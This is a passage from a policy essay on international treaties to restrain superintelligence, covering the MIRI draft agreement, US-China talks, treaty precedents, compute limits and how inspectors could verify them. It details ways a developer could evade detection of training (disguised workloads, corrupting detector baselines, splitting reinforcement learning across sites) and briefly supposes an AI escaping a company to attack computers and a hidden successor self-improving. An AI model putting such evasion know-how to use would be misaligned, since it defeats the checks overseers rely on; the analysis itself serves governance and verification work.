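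Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having each superpower use its own intelligence services to check on the other. The agency would have to give both superpowers everything it learned.

A related version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has different voting rules. This online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes a council of fifteen: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten members elected by the other parties to the treaty. A simple majority could order an inspection, so no state could veto an inspection of itself. But a majority could also overrule the United States or China on a matter either might consider vital to its survival, which would make both less willing to sign.

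As with other decisions, the two council members could amend the main text by agreement, while everyone else could only make recommendations and attend a review conference every three years.

The agreement would have no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions only after alignment researchers have had years of success and experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. A member could leave earlier if extraordinary events endangered its supreme interests, as the Chemical Weapons Convention also allows, but it would have to give twelve months' notice instead of that convention's 90 days. During the notice period, the member would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking machines.

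A government that leaves in order to race has no reason to comply with that last condition. If a company with its own predictor needs only about three months, as in the earlier example based on R1, a state that announced its departure and kept its chips could finish well within the notice period. Scher and colleagues describe stronger measures that they left out of the draft, such as switches that would let each superpower permanently shut down the other's clusters. Chips could also be designed to stop working unless several governments kept renewing their licenses. Either measure would make leaving much less attractive, but it would also let each side cripple the other's economy in an unrelated dispute.

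### Sufficient on paper

Scher and colleagues believe that their proposal would be technically sufficient to hold off superintelligence if governments implemented it today. They repeated this in July 2026, when the report appeared in a conference's proceedings (Scher and colleagues, 2026). But they had warned that the agreement would be harder to enforce once AI could do much of the work of AI research, because developers could then find methods that need less hardware. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* that July thought AI might be close to that point. The claim of technical sufficiency was therefore probably less secure by then than when Scher and colleagues first made it.

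They also say the political will doesn't exist. They concede that the United States would give up its technological lead and that inspections could expose secrets. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft replies that political will for many policies is missing until it appears, for instance after an alarming near miss. The swarm of agents that Amodei cited in September was arguably such a near miss, but no government has responded by limiting what companies may train.

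### A limit on the kind of system

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposes restricting AI systems based on their properties. He describes AGI as a combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. In full AGI, all three match or exceed the best human level. He would let developers build systems that are strong in one or two of these, which he calls tools, but would bar anyone from combining all three.

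He proposes caps on the compute used to train and run AI, so that systems become neither too powerful nor too fast. Developers who combined the three properties would be strictly liable for any harm, so a victim wouldn't have to prove carelessness. Those who built more limited systems would get some protection from lawsuits. The most dangerous systems would need extensive safety guarantees before anyone could develop them. Governments could begin with oversight and liability at home while they negotiated the rest.

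This would fix a weakness in the MIRI draft, where a dangerous system could stay under the cap if it took little compute to train. But it would also forbid much of what the imitator plan depends on. A faithful copy of an able scientist, working unsupervised, would be autonomous, general and intelligent. To stay within the limits, it would have to imitate scientists at only one narrow task or wait for a person's approval at each step. An imitator of an average office worker might be allowed without such restrictions. Cohen's idea of running great numbers of imitators faster than human thought would also conflict with the cap on compute for running AI systems.

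The new danger is that autonomy is easy to add. Someone with a capable, general tool can make it an agent by writing a short program that turns each answer into the tool's next instruction. If powerful tools were widespread, it would therefore be easy to build what Aguirre wants to prevent.

### A shared laboratory

States could also put most of the world's frontier compute under one international body. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a version of this, the Multinational AGI Consortium, in 2023. It would be the only institution with permission to develop advanced AI. Its member states would ban all other advanced development and share the benefits.

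Pooling the chips would make Cohen's *f*, the careful side's lead in compute, very large. Suppose the body held 80% of frontier compute and the largest holdout had 5%, making *f* 16. If the body needed six months to train imitators, that holdout, with equally good methods and no stolen predictor, would need at least eight years to build a dangerous system. The body could also study optimization-trained systems in one place under close supervision. Members would be less afraid of falling behind the leader, because they would jointly own it.

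Whoever gained control of the body would have the same sixteenfold lead over everyone else. That might be its director or the government of the country where the data centers stand. A thief could copy the world's best models from a single site. The body's staff would have joined to build advanced AI, so they would probably press for a successor to those models, and no outside laboratory could check their claims that it was safe.

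States considered a plan like this in 1946, when the United States proposed that an international authority own or manage all dangerous nuclear work, and that no country be able to veto the punishment of violators. The Americans would give up their bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and wouldn't give up its veto, and the plan failed. Today the United States would have to decide when to hand over its chips, and China how long to wait for them. The MIRI draft avoids this problem by leaving chips with their owners, under inspection.

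### How far the United States and China have come

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. After the first meeting, in Beijing in May, MLex's *US, China agree on AI safeguards for advanced models* (2026) reported that they had agreed to establish shared guardrails. But the two governments had not publicly agreed on what the guardrails would cover, and The Next Web found no schedule, working group or signed text.

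The second summit, in Washington from September 23 to 25, had more definite results. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives China's official list. The seventh item sets up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and a channel for the governments to contact each other about AI incidents. It doesn't restrict what anyone may build, but the channel could be valuable in an emergency, since an AI that escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese computers might look like an act of war.

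The American text is almost identical to the Chinese one, except that it refers to "super intelligence" where the Chinese one refers to AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that this is Trump's preferred name for the whole technology. A negotiator who proposed a ban on superintelligence would first have to settle what the word means.

In Shenzhen on November 19, Trump warned that regulating AI could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted the technology to stay under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but he gave no details (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI, which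 he counted among the trip's major achievements (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Even if both sides keep to it, the agreement would not stop a company in either country from building AI stronger than human-level imitators.

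MIRI doesn't expect states to adopt its draft in one leap, and it outlines a series of smaller steps. The two countries have taken one of the early ones:

| Step | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Joint pledge not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | None published |
| Secure channel between senior officials | Agreed in September, for AI incidents |
| Regular disclosure of powerful systems and their hardware | None published |
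| Advance notice of major training runs | None published |
| Negotiated limits on training, with joint tests of inspection methods | None published |

### Export controls

American limits on chip sales to China make restraint easier for American developers but make an agreement with China harder to reach. They preserve the lead in compute that gives careful American developers time and that Amodei's plan depends on. But a country that can't buy the best chips will suspect that a freeze on AI is meant to keep it in second place. It also has a strong reason to build its own chip industry, which foreign inspectors would find harder to track than shipments from Nvidia.

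The two policies have conflicted repeatedly. The United States tightened its restrictions just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). It had earlier licensed some sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to Chinese buyers, but Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, found in September that the licensed chips still weren't reaching buyers. The new US–China Board of Trade is unlikely to resolve the conflict because it appears to deal only with "non-sensitive goods", which exclude advanced chips, AI and export controls, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*.

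Under the MIRI draft, China could buy chips as a member, so the controls would give it a reason to join. The order of steps would be hard to agree on. The United States would want inspectors in place before it delivered any chips, because nobody can take them back afterward, but China would then be opening its data centers in return for a promise of chips. The two countries could start by limiting sales to data centers that both already inspect.

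### Whether authoritarian states would cheat

Many Americans doubt that China would keep such an agreement. An authoritarian government can hide a project more easily because it can imprison engineers who talk and there is no independent press to expose the work. In the United States, reporters, lawsuits and departing employees would probably reveal a secret successor sooner. If China cheated undetected, the agreement would restrain only the United States.

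Scher and colleagues assume that each side will suspect the other of hiding chips, so under their draft each superpower would run its own checks rather than rely on trust. Members would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. The paper argues that cheating brings no real gain because everybody loses a race to superintelligence, but that argument persuades only a government that already believes in the danger. A government that puts the risk at 10% will still see much to gain, and in the two-party example it kept its promise only if it faced at least a 40% chance of being caught.

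China has a similar worry about the United States, but it may fear open withdrawal more than secret cheating. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after giving the required notice. A Chinese leader who accepted a freeze would have to consider that the next American president might withdraw from it.

### One treaty that failed and one that held

Scher and colleagues cite a long list of earlier agreements for their draft, and are careful to add that a precedent shows only that states can agree to something, not that it will work. The record is mixed even on their list. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the great powers scrap dozens of warships, but Japan gave notice in 1934 and was soon building without limits. States banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them widely. Nearly every country has joined the NPT, yet India, Pakistan and Israel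 stayed outside and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea left and did the same. When negotiators couldn't detect something reliably, they often didn't ban it. The test ban of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests for this reason. (Katja Grace's examples of restraint, such as human cloning, mostly needed no treaty at all.)

The Soviet Union's breach of the Biological Weapons Convention is the clearest case of secret defection. The convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, with the Soviet Union as one of its three official sponsors. At about the same time, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that secretly worked on weapons. The whole weapons program eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and Soviet officials blamed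 the deaths on bad meat.

The convention had no inspectors. It neither exposed the Soviet program nor convinced the people running it that the United States was complying. A state that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The outside world got its first detailed account of the program in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes, defected to Britain. Boris Yeltsin admitted the program in 1992. Ken Alibek, a senior official who also defected, later wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed the Americans had really stopped.

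The same government accepted much tougher checks on missiles. Mikhail Gorbachev signed the START I treaty in July 1991, while the biological program was still running. It limited each side to 6,000 nuclear warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers, so each had to retire more than 4,000 warheads. The two sides exchanged the coordinates of their weapons and shared almost all the data their missiles transmitted during test flights. Inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years. Both sides reached the limits by the 2001 deadline, and the treaty expired in 2009.

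By then Russia had replaced the Soviet Union and was much more open, which surely helped. But the Soviet Union itself had let American inspectors monitor the gate of a missile factory from 1988, under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Those inspections ended after thirteen years. The United States later accused Russia of testing a missile that the treaty banned, and withdrew in 2019. These few cases suggest, but don't prove, that inspection matters more than the type of government.

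Some of the conditions behind START I also hold for AI. Large clusters of chips are easier to find than a few fermenters in a vaccine plant, and the two main parties have their own satellites and spies. But the final stage of training is more like the work at Biopreparat, since the same staff could do legal or illegal work in the same building. Missile inspectors mostly had to count, but chips also have paying customers, so AI inspectors would have to check how the chips are used.

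START I also left a wide margin for error. Each side kept thousands of warheads, so a rival that hid ten more would have gained almost nothing. The NPT has survived four new nuclear powers. But a single successor built in secret could be enough to defeat an agreement on AI. There would also be much less time to catch a cheater. Biopreparat operated for about fifteen years before a defector exposed it, while a developer with a good predictor and enough chips might finish a successor in a few months.

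## Limiting training compute and checking that the limit is kept

Most proposals for restraint limit compute because inspectors can measure it. The other ingredients of an AI are easier to hide, since training code fits on a disk and researchers carry the methods in their heads. Nor can anyone tell how capable a system will be until it has been trained. Chips are physical objects that cost tens of thousands of dollars each and come from very few firms. Besides TSMC, these are mainly NVIDIA, which designs most of the chips, and the two or three companies that make most of the specialized memory beside the processor.

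Large sites are also hard to hide. Their size is usually measured in NVIDIA H100 chips, each of which draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and the cooling. A site with 100,000 H100s needs about as much electricity as 100,000 American homes. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites with 10,000 chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and they expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

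### From parameters to chips

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and its training text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To predict a token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much work again, which makes six operations per parameter per token. With *N* parameters and *D* tokens, training therefore takes about

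$C \approx 6ND$

Training a model takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token. For 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that is 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Running the finished model takes only about two operations per parameter per token, because its parameters are no longer being adjusted.

A realistic rate for an H100 is 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At that rate, 1,000 chips would do 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second and reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 29 days. They would need six months to train the 70-billion-parameter model, while 10,000 chips would need 18 days. Anyone with enough chips can break a FLOP limit quickly, so inspectors have to watch the chips as well as the training runs.

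### The limits in the draft agreement

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues sets these limits:

| Training run | Rule | Time to reach the limit on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| New model, above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | 2 years |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned | 73 days |
| Any run above 10²² FLOP that isn't banned | Needs approval and monitoring | 7.3 days |
| Any run below 10²² FLOP | Free | |

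The times are calculated for chips using eight-bit arithmetic, which is less precise but roughly doubles their speed. The ban on new models starts below the 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that DeepSeek used to train V3. Scher and colleagues set the threshold low partly because training methods may improve.

For a plan based on imitators, the limit on further training matters most, because it covers the step from a predictor to an optimization-trained system. An outside estimate puts R1's reasoning training at 6 × 10²³ FLOP, six times the limit, so the draft would forbid repeating that training on an existing predictor. The limit would also need a rule for adding up successive runs, or a developer could split the same training into seven runs that are each under the limit.

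The rules on chips would apply to any set with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips would count as one set if they are in the same place, work on the same task or have links faster than 25 gigabits a second. Within 120 days, each country would have to move all such sets into declared sites and give the agency a register of them, with serial numbers where possible. It would update the register at least every 90 days. Anyone who wanted to move chips would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval, and inspectors could watch the move. A broken chip would count as a working one until the agency certified its destruction.

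Smaller sets of chips could stay where they were, provided their owners didn't link them or rotate them among sites to avoid monitoring. Scher and colleagues chose a threshold of 16 because few individuals own that many and because a banned run on so few chips would be too slow to be practical.

### How ready the checks are

*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report of July 2025, concludes that states could verify many agreements without speculative technology, although some would need major investment first. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that the vast majority of the methods they studied still needed years of research. The two views are compatible, because inspectors with access to a data center can often make up for missing technology. Verification depends more on devices that don't exist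 yet when a state allows less access.

| Method | What it can catch | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and factory monitoring | New chips that go missing | Feasible soon, but no worldwide registry exists |
| Location checks by signal delay | Chips moved to another region | Software feasible soon |
| Site inspections | Undeclared chips at known sites | In use for nuclear and chemical treaties |
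| Readings of power and chip activity | Training on declared chips | Prototypes |
| Re-running logged work | False accounts of what chips did | Designs, with no shared cluster built |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Training spread across the groups | Experiments |
| Licenses and counters inside chips | Use without permission or beyond a quota | Proposals |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and spying | Any breach, including hidden sites | In use in other fields |

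### Counting chips and visiting sites

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centers, because developers can now make many separate sites work as one. New chips are easier to track. Inspectors would follow them from the factories that make the processors and memory, through packaging and testing, to a declared site. To find older chips, each government would have to search its own territory, using sales records and interviews with the technicians who build data centers, while foreign inspectors observed.

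Even a very good count misses a dangerous number of chips. If the world had ten million H100s and the registry covered 99% of them, 100,000 would be missing. Together, those could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in seven hours.

A trusted server could help to verify a chip's location by timing its replies. The server sends the chip a coded challenge, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The method can show that a chip has left the country but not that it has moved across town. It also fails if someone extracts the key and answers from a different machine, or if owners decline to install the software it requires.

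On-site inspectors can count chips, look for tampering, and install cameras and seals. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities. But visiting a reported site can't reveal unreported ones, and inspectors can't tell what servers are computing by looking at them.

Staff may be harder to find than equipment. Uppsala University (2026) puts the pay of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspector skilled enough to recognize a disguised training run could probably earn several times as much training models at an AI company.

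Governments also have to decide how much doubt about compliance they can accept. During the test-ban talks of the early 1960s, seismologists couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, and the two sides argued over how many inspections to allow each year. According to War on the Rocks, each side's number was a political judgment about how much uncertainty was tolerable, not the result of a technical calculation.

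### Why a site that runs imitators is hard to clear

Suppose a country runs a million copies of a 70-billion-parameter imitator, each producing 100 tokens a second. At two operations per parameter per token, they use 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a second, the output of about 35,000 chips at the earlier rate. The real number of chips would be higher, because chips are less efficient at running a model than at training one. Every five days, the copies do as much arithmetic as it took to train the imitator. If the country switched all these chips to training, it would pass the 10²³ FLOP limit in about two hours.

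That makes compute accounting difficult. The owner logs every job, and inspectors check that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. A run of 10²³ FLOP is about 0.02% of this site's yearly compute. Chips that fail, idle or wait for data would waste far more than that, so accounts that balance to within 1% could still hide more than forty forbidden runs.

Inspectors can test the logs by repeating some of the recorded jobs. If 1% of the entries are false, repeating 300 randomly chosen ones gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes repeating the jobs on small clusters that both sides have physically secured, so that neither can copy the other's models. No such cluster exists yet. Developers can also prepare code and data that pass a partial check while hiding something else,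 and the paper lists tests for such tricks among the unsolved research problems.

### Reading a chip's power and activity

Training a model leaves physical traces that running it doesn't, because the chip must also calculate and apply adjustments to the model's parameters. Three studies from 2026 tried to detect those traces without looking at the code or data.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tried to detect training from nine readings that NVIDIA chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Their program distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3% of harmless runs. They then spent five rounds inventing ways to fool it, and tested it each time on a kind of disguise it hadn't seen. It detected at least 90% of the training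 in 15 of the 20 kinds of disguise, but accuracy on the hardest cases ranged from 43% to 87%. A state that controls the chips' software could also falsify the readings unless the hardware prevented it.

An outside sensor avoids that problem. Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe to a chip's power supply and made 930 five-second recordings of the current. Software separated training from running a model and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy, on models it hadn't seen. A version hardened against disguises caught at least 99% of the training under three of four disguises. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports that detection fell to between 48% and 88% under the fourth, which was training a small add-on to the model, diluted with other work, and that a separate test for each parameter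 update brought detection back to at least 98%.

Kimpson built a detector that learned from recordings of permitted work, rather than of training, and flagged anything different. In 23 hours of recordings from one NVIDIA H200, it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in ways it had not been exposed to. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden inside ordinary use, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

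These are very good results for one chip running a 168-million-parameter model, but at the same false-alarm rate, a site with 35,000 chips would produce about 95,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for many chips behaving oddly together, and nobody has shown how well that works against a developer who tries to evade it.

The recordings of permitted work are also a weak point. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm level, the detector completely missed one kind of hidden training and raised no false alarms to reveal the problem. An owner could cause this by secretly training during the inspectors' first visit. Inspectors can identify some corrupted detectors by checking whether they detect known training, but this one passed that test and still missed the disguised version.

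### Reinforcement learning looks like ordinary use

These detectors look for the moment when a chip adjusts the model. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning spends most of its time on an earlier step, when the model produces the attempts that will be scored. That step takes longer because the model writes each attempt one token at a time, while the adjustment can process all the tokens together.

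The proportions are different when measured in operations. Each token in an attempt takes about two operations per parameter to produce and another six to learn from. A legal limit therefore has to specify whether attempts count toward the total, including the many that a developer discards. If attempts don't count, a developer can do a lot of reinforcement learning while reporting only the adjustments.

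The two halves, running the model and adjusting it, can also happen on different chips. One building can run the model on thousands of tasks, as a permitted imitator site already does, and send the attempts to a smaller building that adjusts the model. A perfect training detector in the first building would find nothing, because no chip there is training. The owner could even use the imitators' real work, by recording which attempts succeeded.

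Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between chips. Groups of, say, 128 chips would have fast links inside the group and very slow ones to everything else. The slow links could easily carry an imitator's text, since 100 tokens a second is a few hundred bytes. Ordinary training has to send much more data. For a 70-billion-parameter model, one full set of adjustments to the weights is about 140 gigabytes, which takes three seconds over a fast data-center link and 19 minutes over a one-gigabit link. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* describes experiments on AI chips to test this idea, which had rested on theoretical calculations.

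The difficulty is again reinforcement learning. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* points out that the buildings need to exchange very little while the model makes its attempts, so slow links may not delay the training much. Developers do have to send the updated model back to the buildings between rounds, but they can compress the changes or confine them to a small add-on. Imitators that watch video or operate computers would also need faster incoming links, which would make it easier to bring in an updated model.

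For this plan, inspectors could make a simpler check of whether the site is still running the registered imitator. The model that makes the second round of attempts is different from the one that made the first, so a rule that only unchanged, registered models may run would break the cycle. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design that could check this. Taps on the network cables record what goes in and out, the owner commits to the record in a way that prevents later changes, and inspectors re-run random samples in a sealed cluster. If the site has used a different model, some of the recorded answers won't match those from the re-run.

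This is still a design, and it leaves two gaps. Rounding can make two chips give slightly different answers to the same question, so inspectors have to accept small mismatches, which a developer can use to hide cheating. A developer could also collect attempts from the unchanged imitator and use them to make one large adjustment somewhere else. One round should achieve much less than hundreds of rounds, but it could be enough to start a successor that then improves at a hidden site. Still, this check has an advantage over a general limit on AI. If everyone has agreed to run only a short list of fixed models, any other model is a breach, and nobody has to work out what it was for.

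### Controls inside the chip and the Compute Pause Button

Governments could also try to make forbidden training impossible. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a "Compute Pause Button", a set of measures that together would let governments stop all training above a chosen amount of compute. The measures fall under three headings:

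- **Technical.** Chips stop after a set number of operations, need a license that expires, or can make fast connections only to a fixed set of other chips.
- **Traceability.** A worldwide registry follows chips and key materials, and sellers verify who their customers are.
- **Regulatory.** Governments control exports and limit how many chips factories may make.

Each measure needs a rule, a way to enforce it, and a way to check compliance afterward. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare these to a tax code, withholding tax from wages, and an audit. They would lower the compute limit whenever a new model matched an older one's test scores with less compute. The paper mostly organizes existing ideas, many of them from Scher and Thiergart. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some measures are not ready, particularly those that require hardware changes.

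Ansari examined 20 such mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty most needs are the least developed. Cloud companies' records, inspections and export controls exist now. Counters that track a chip's operations, cryptographic proof of what a training run did, and built-in off-switches all need research. The added hardware would take up little of a chip. One design puts 10,000 small security circuits on each chip, with about 40,000 transistors apiece, which would total 0.5% of an H100's transistors. Time is a bigger obstacle. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough of the world's chips to have the feature. If chipmakers started today, they would reach that point between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Scher and colleagues hope that adding devices to existing chips would take only one or two years, once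 a secure design exists and inspectors know where the chips are.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) finds that security features already on the market are insufficient against an opponent with large resources, who owns the chips and can take them apart. Ansari expects that even a state couldn't take apart thousands of chips by hand, so a realistic aim is for tampering to leave evidence that inspectors can find. The more serious threat is a weakness added during design or manufacturing, because it would affect every chip. China would have reason to fear such a weakness in American designs.

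A counter inside the chip also can't distinguish training from running imitators, which itself takes many operations. A quota high enough for a year of ordinary use would therefore allow plenty of training, and lowering it enough to prevent training would shut the imitators down. An expiring license avoids this problem if the authority renews it only for sites that pass inspection, but then inspectors have to detect training by other means, and the chip only enforces their findings.

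### People who know

A secret training run needs people to install the chips, write the code and keep the run going, and any of them might reveal it. Three of the six ways to check compliance that Baker and colleagues describe depend on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. These need no new technology and can reveal any kind of breach, including a site that inspectors don't know about. How well they work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal or frightened those people are.

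An agreement could encourage people to report illegal training by offering them rewards. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties, and the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which has passed the Senate, would reward people who report illegal chip exports. Interviewing technical staff is also practical, since Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have only about 5,000 of them in total.

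The other three methods in Baker and colleagues' scheme are security features in chips, taps on the cables between chips, and outside sensors such as power meters. The researchers consider all six methods largely independent, so combining weak ones can raise the chance of detection. If three independent methods each had a one-in-six chance of catching a cheat, there would be a 42% chance that at least one succeeded, slightly more than the 40% that deterred cheating in the earlier two-party example. But a government determined to hide a project may defeat several methods at once, for instance by staffing a military base with people who can't leave and keeping inspectors away.

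### Training spread over many small sites

A developer can also avoid inspection by keeping every site below the size threshold. Companies already train models across several data centers, as *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes OpenAI did with GPT-4.5, but those sites are huge and have excellent connections. Newer methods need only an ordinary internet connection, because each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites exchange compressed summaries of the changes.

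Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, calculated what distributed training would cost a developer who kept every site within the draft agreement's 16-chip limit. Rahman assumed that the sites have connections of 100 megabits a second, slower than the average American household's, and that the developer has up to two years.

| Training compute | Sites | Cost of hardware | Single-site training that would give an equally good model |
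|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (draft agreement's ban) | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (EU threshold) | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP (Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 10²⁶ FLOP (California threshold) | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The last column shows that the method becomes less efficient at larger scales. At 10²⁶ FLOP, one large site could match the resulting model with about a fifth of the compute. The larger figures are uncertain because the biggest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, and Rahman's estimates of lost efficiency come from experiments with at most 16 copies of the model. The draft agreement would ban research into better ways of distributing training, but the methods in his calculation are already public.

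A network with many sites is easier to discover than one with few. If each site independently had a 1% chance of exposure, the chance that inspectors would find at least one would be 2% for two sites, 29% for 34 and almost 100% for 625. Finding one might not stop the training, since some methods tolerate the loss of a site, but inspectors would learn what to look for.

Rahman therefore favors measures that force a cheater to use more sites. The draft counts only a chip's speed, so 50 older A100 chips stay under the limit. Yet they have three times as much memory as 16 H100s and can hold a much larger model. If the limit also counted memory, a cheater would need about five times as many sites to train an equally good model, and a 10²⁵ FLOP run would be about 50% more expensive. With 170 sites instead of 34, the chance of exposure in the example rises from 29% to 82%. Rahman also recommends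 chip registries, surprise inspections and rewards for whistleblowers, though he rates whistleblowing as highly effective against companies and weak against states. He doesn't expect monitoring internet traffic to help much, because the sites send no more data than a household does.

All of these figures are for training a model from scratch, which is the hardest part to spread across sites. A developer who already has a good predictor needs far less compute. R1's added training took 147,000 GPU hours, which ten sites with 16 similar chips each could supply in 38 days. At the 2025 price, the chips would cost about $5 million. Each site could run a model as large as DeepSeek's V3 but would lack the memory to adjust all of it in the usual way, so the developer would have to split the model between sites or train a small add-on. With ten sites, the chance of exposure in the example is under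 10%. The predictor wouldn't be hard to get, since DeepSeek has put V3's base model online for anyone to download.

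## How imitators used as AI researchers weaken the restraint

A limit on training compute holds back AI ability only as long as training methods stay the same. People improve those methods every year, and imitators of good AI researchers could help them do it faster. A plan that keeps imitators in use therefore leaves people a way to build stronger AI without exceeding the compute limit.

### From permitted research to a hidden successor

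Suppose a developer uses some of its imitators for AI research. They suggest experiments, write the code and study the results, as the people they copy would. Through some of these experiments, they find ways to get the same ability from less compute, which raises algorithmic efficiency. Eventually, training a successor no longer requires a large registered data center, and somebody trains one on hardware that inspectors don't track.

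Only the last step breaks a limit on training. The imitators never change, so inspectors who check that a site still runs the registered model find nothing wrong. If the successor then takes over the research, recursive self-improvement begins, but the restraint has failed by then.

Imitators could add a very large number of AI researchers. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. In the earlier example, a country ran a million copies of a 70-billion-parameter imitator. If one copy in a hundred worked on AI around the clock at a human pace, they would work as many hours as 42,000 full-time employees. By the same arithmetic, 16 H100s, which the draft agreement lets an owner keep unregistered, could run up to about 450 copies.

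### How fast the compute requirement falls

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the rise in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of threefold. At the sixfold rate, a model that takes $C_0$ FLOP to train today has an equally able counterpart after *t* years that takes

$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{6^t}$

The requirement halves about every 4.6 months. If imitators made research run three times as fast, one year would bring the fall that otherwise takes three. For a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, the requirement becomes:

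| Time from now | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year | Sixfold, with research three times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²³ |
| 2 years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 × 10²¹ |
| 3 years | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ | 9.9 × 10¹⁸ |

The draft agreement bans new models above 10²⁴ FLOP. If the compute needed to train a given model falls sixfold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today could be trained within that limit after 31 months, or after ten if research went three times as fast. By Rahman's figures, hiding a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes only two unregistered sites, compared with 4,706 for 10²⁶.

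The figures in the last column can't hold for long. A run of 9.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP would take 16 H100s about ten minutes, and nobody expects to train a leading model that quickly on so few chips. The compute needed must have a lower limit, but nobody knows what it is.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the result from Ho and colleagues, who place many models and benchmarks on one scale of ability and compare how much compute models from different dates needed to reach the same level. The result covers everything besides compute that raised scores, including better data, and it concerns test scores, not the ability to cause a catastrophe. It is also an average over years when companies were rapidly buying more chips for experiments, and a strict restraint would stop that buying.

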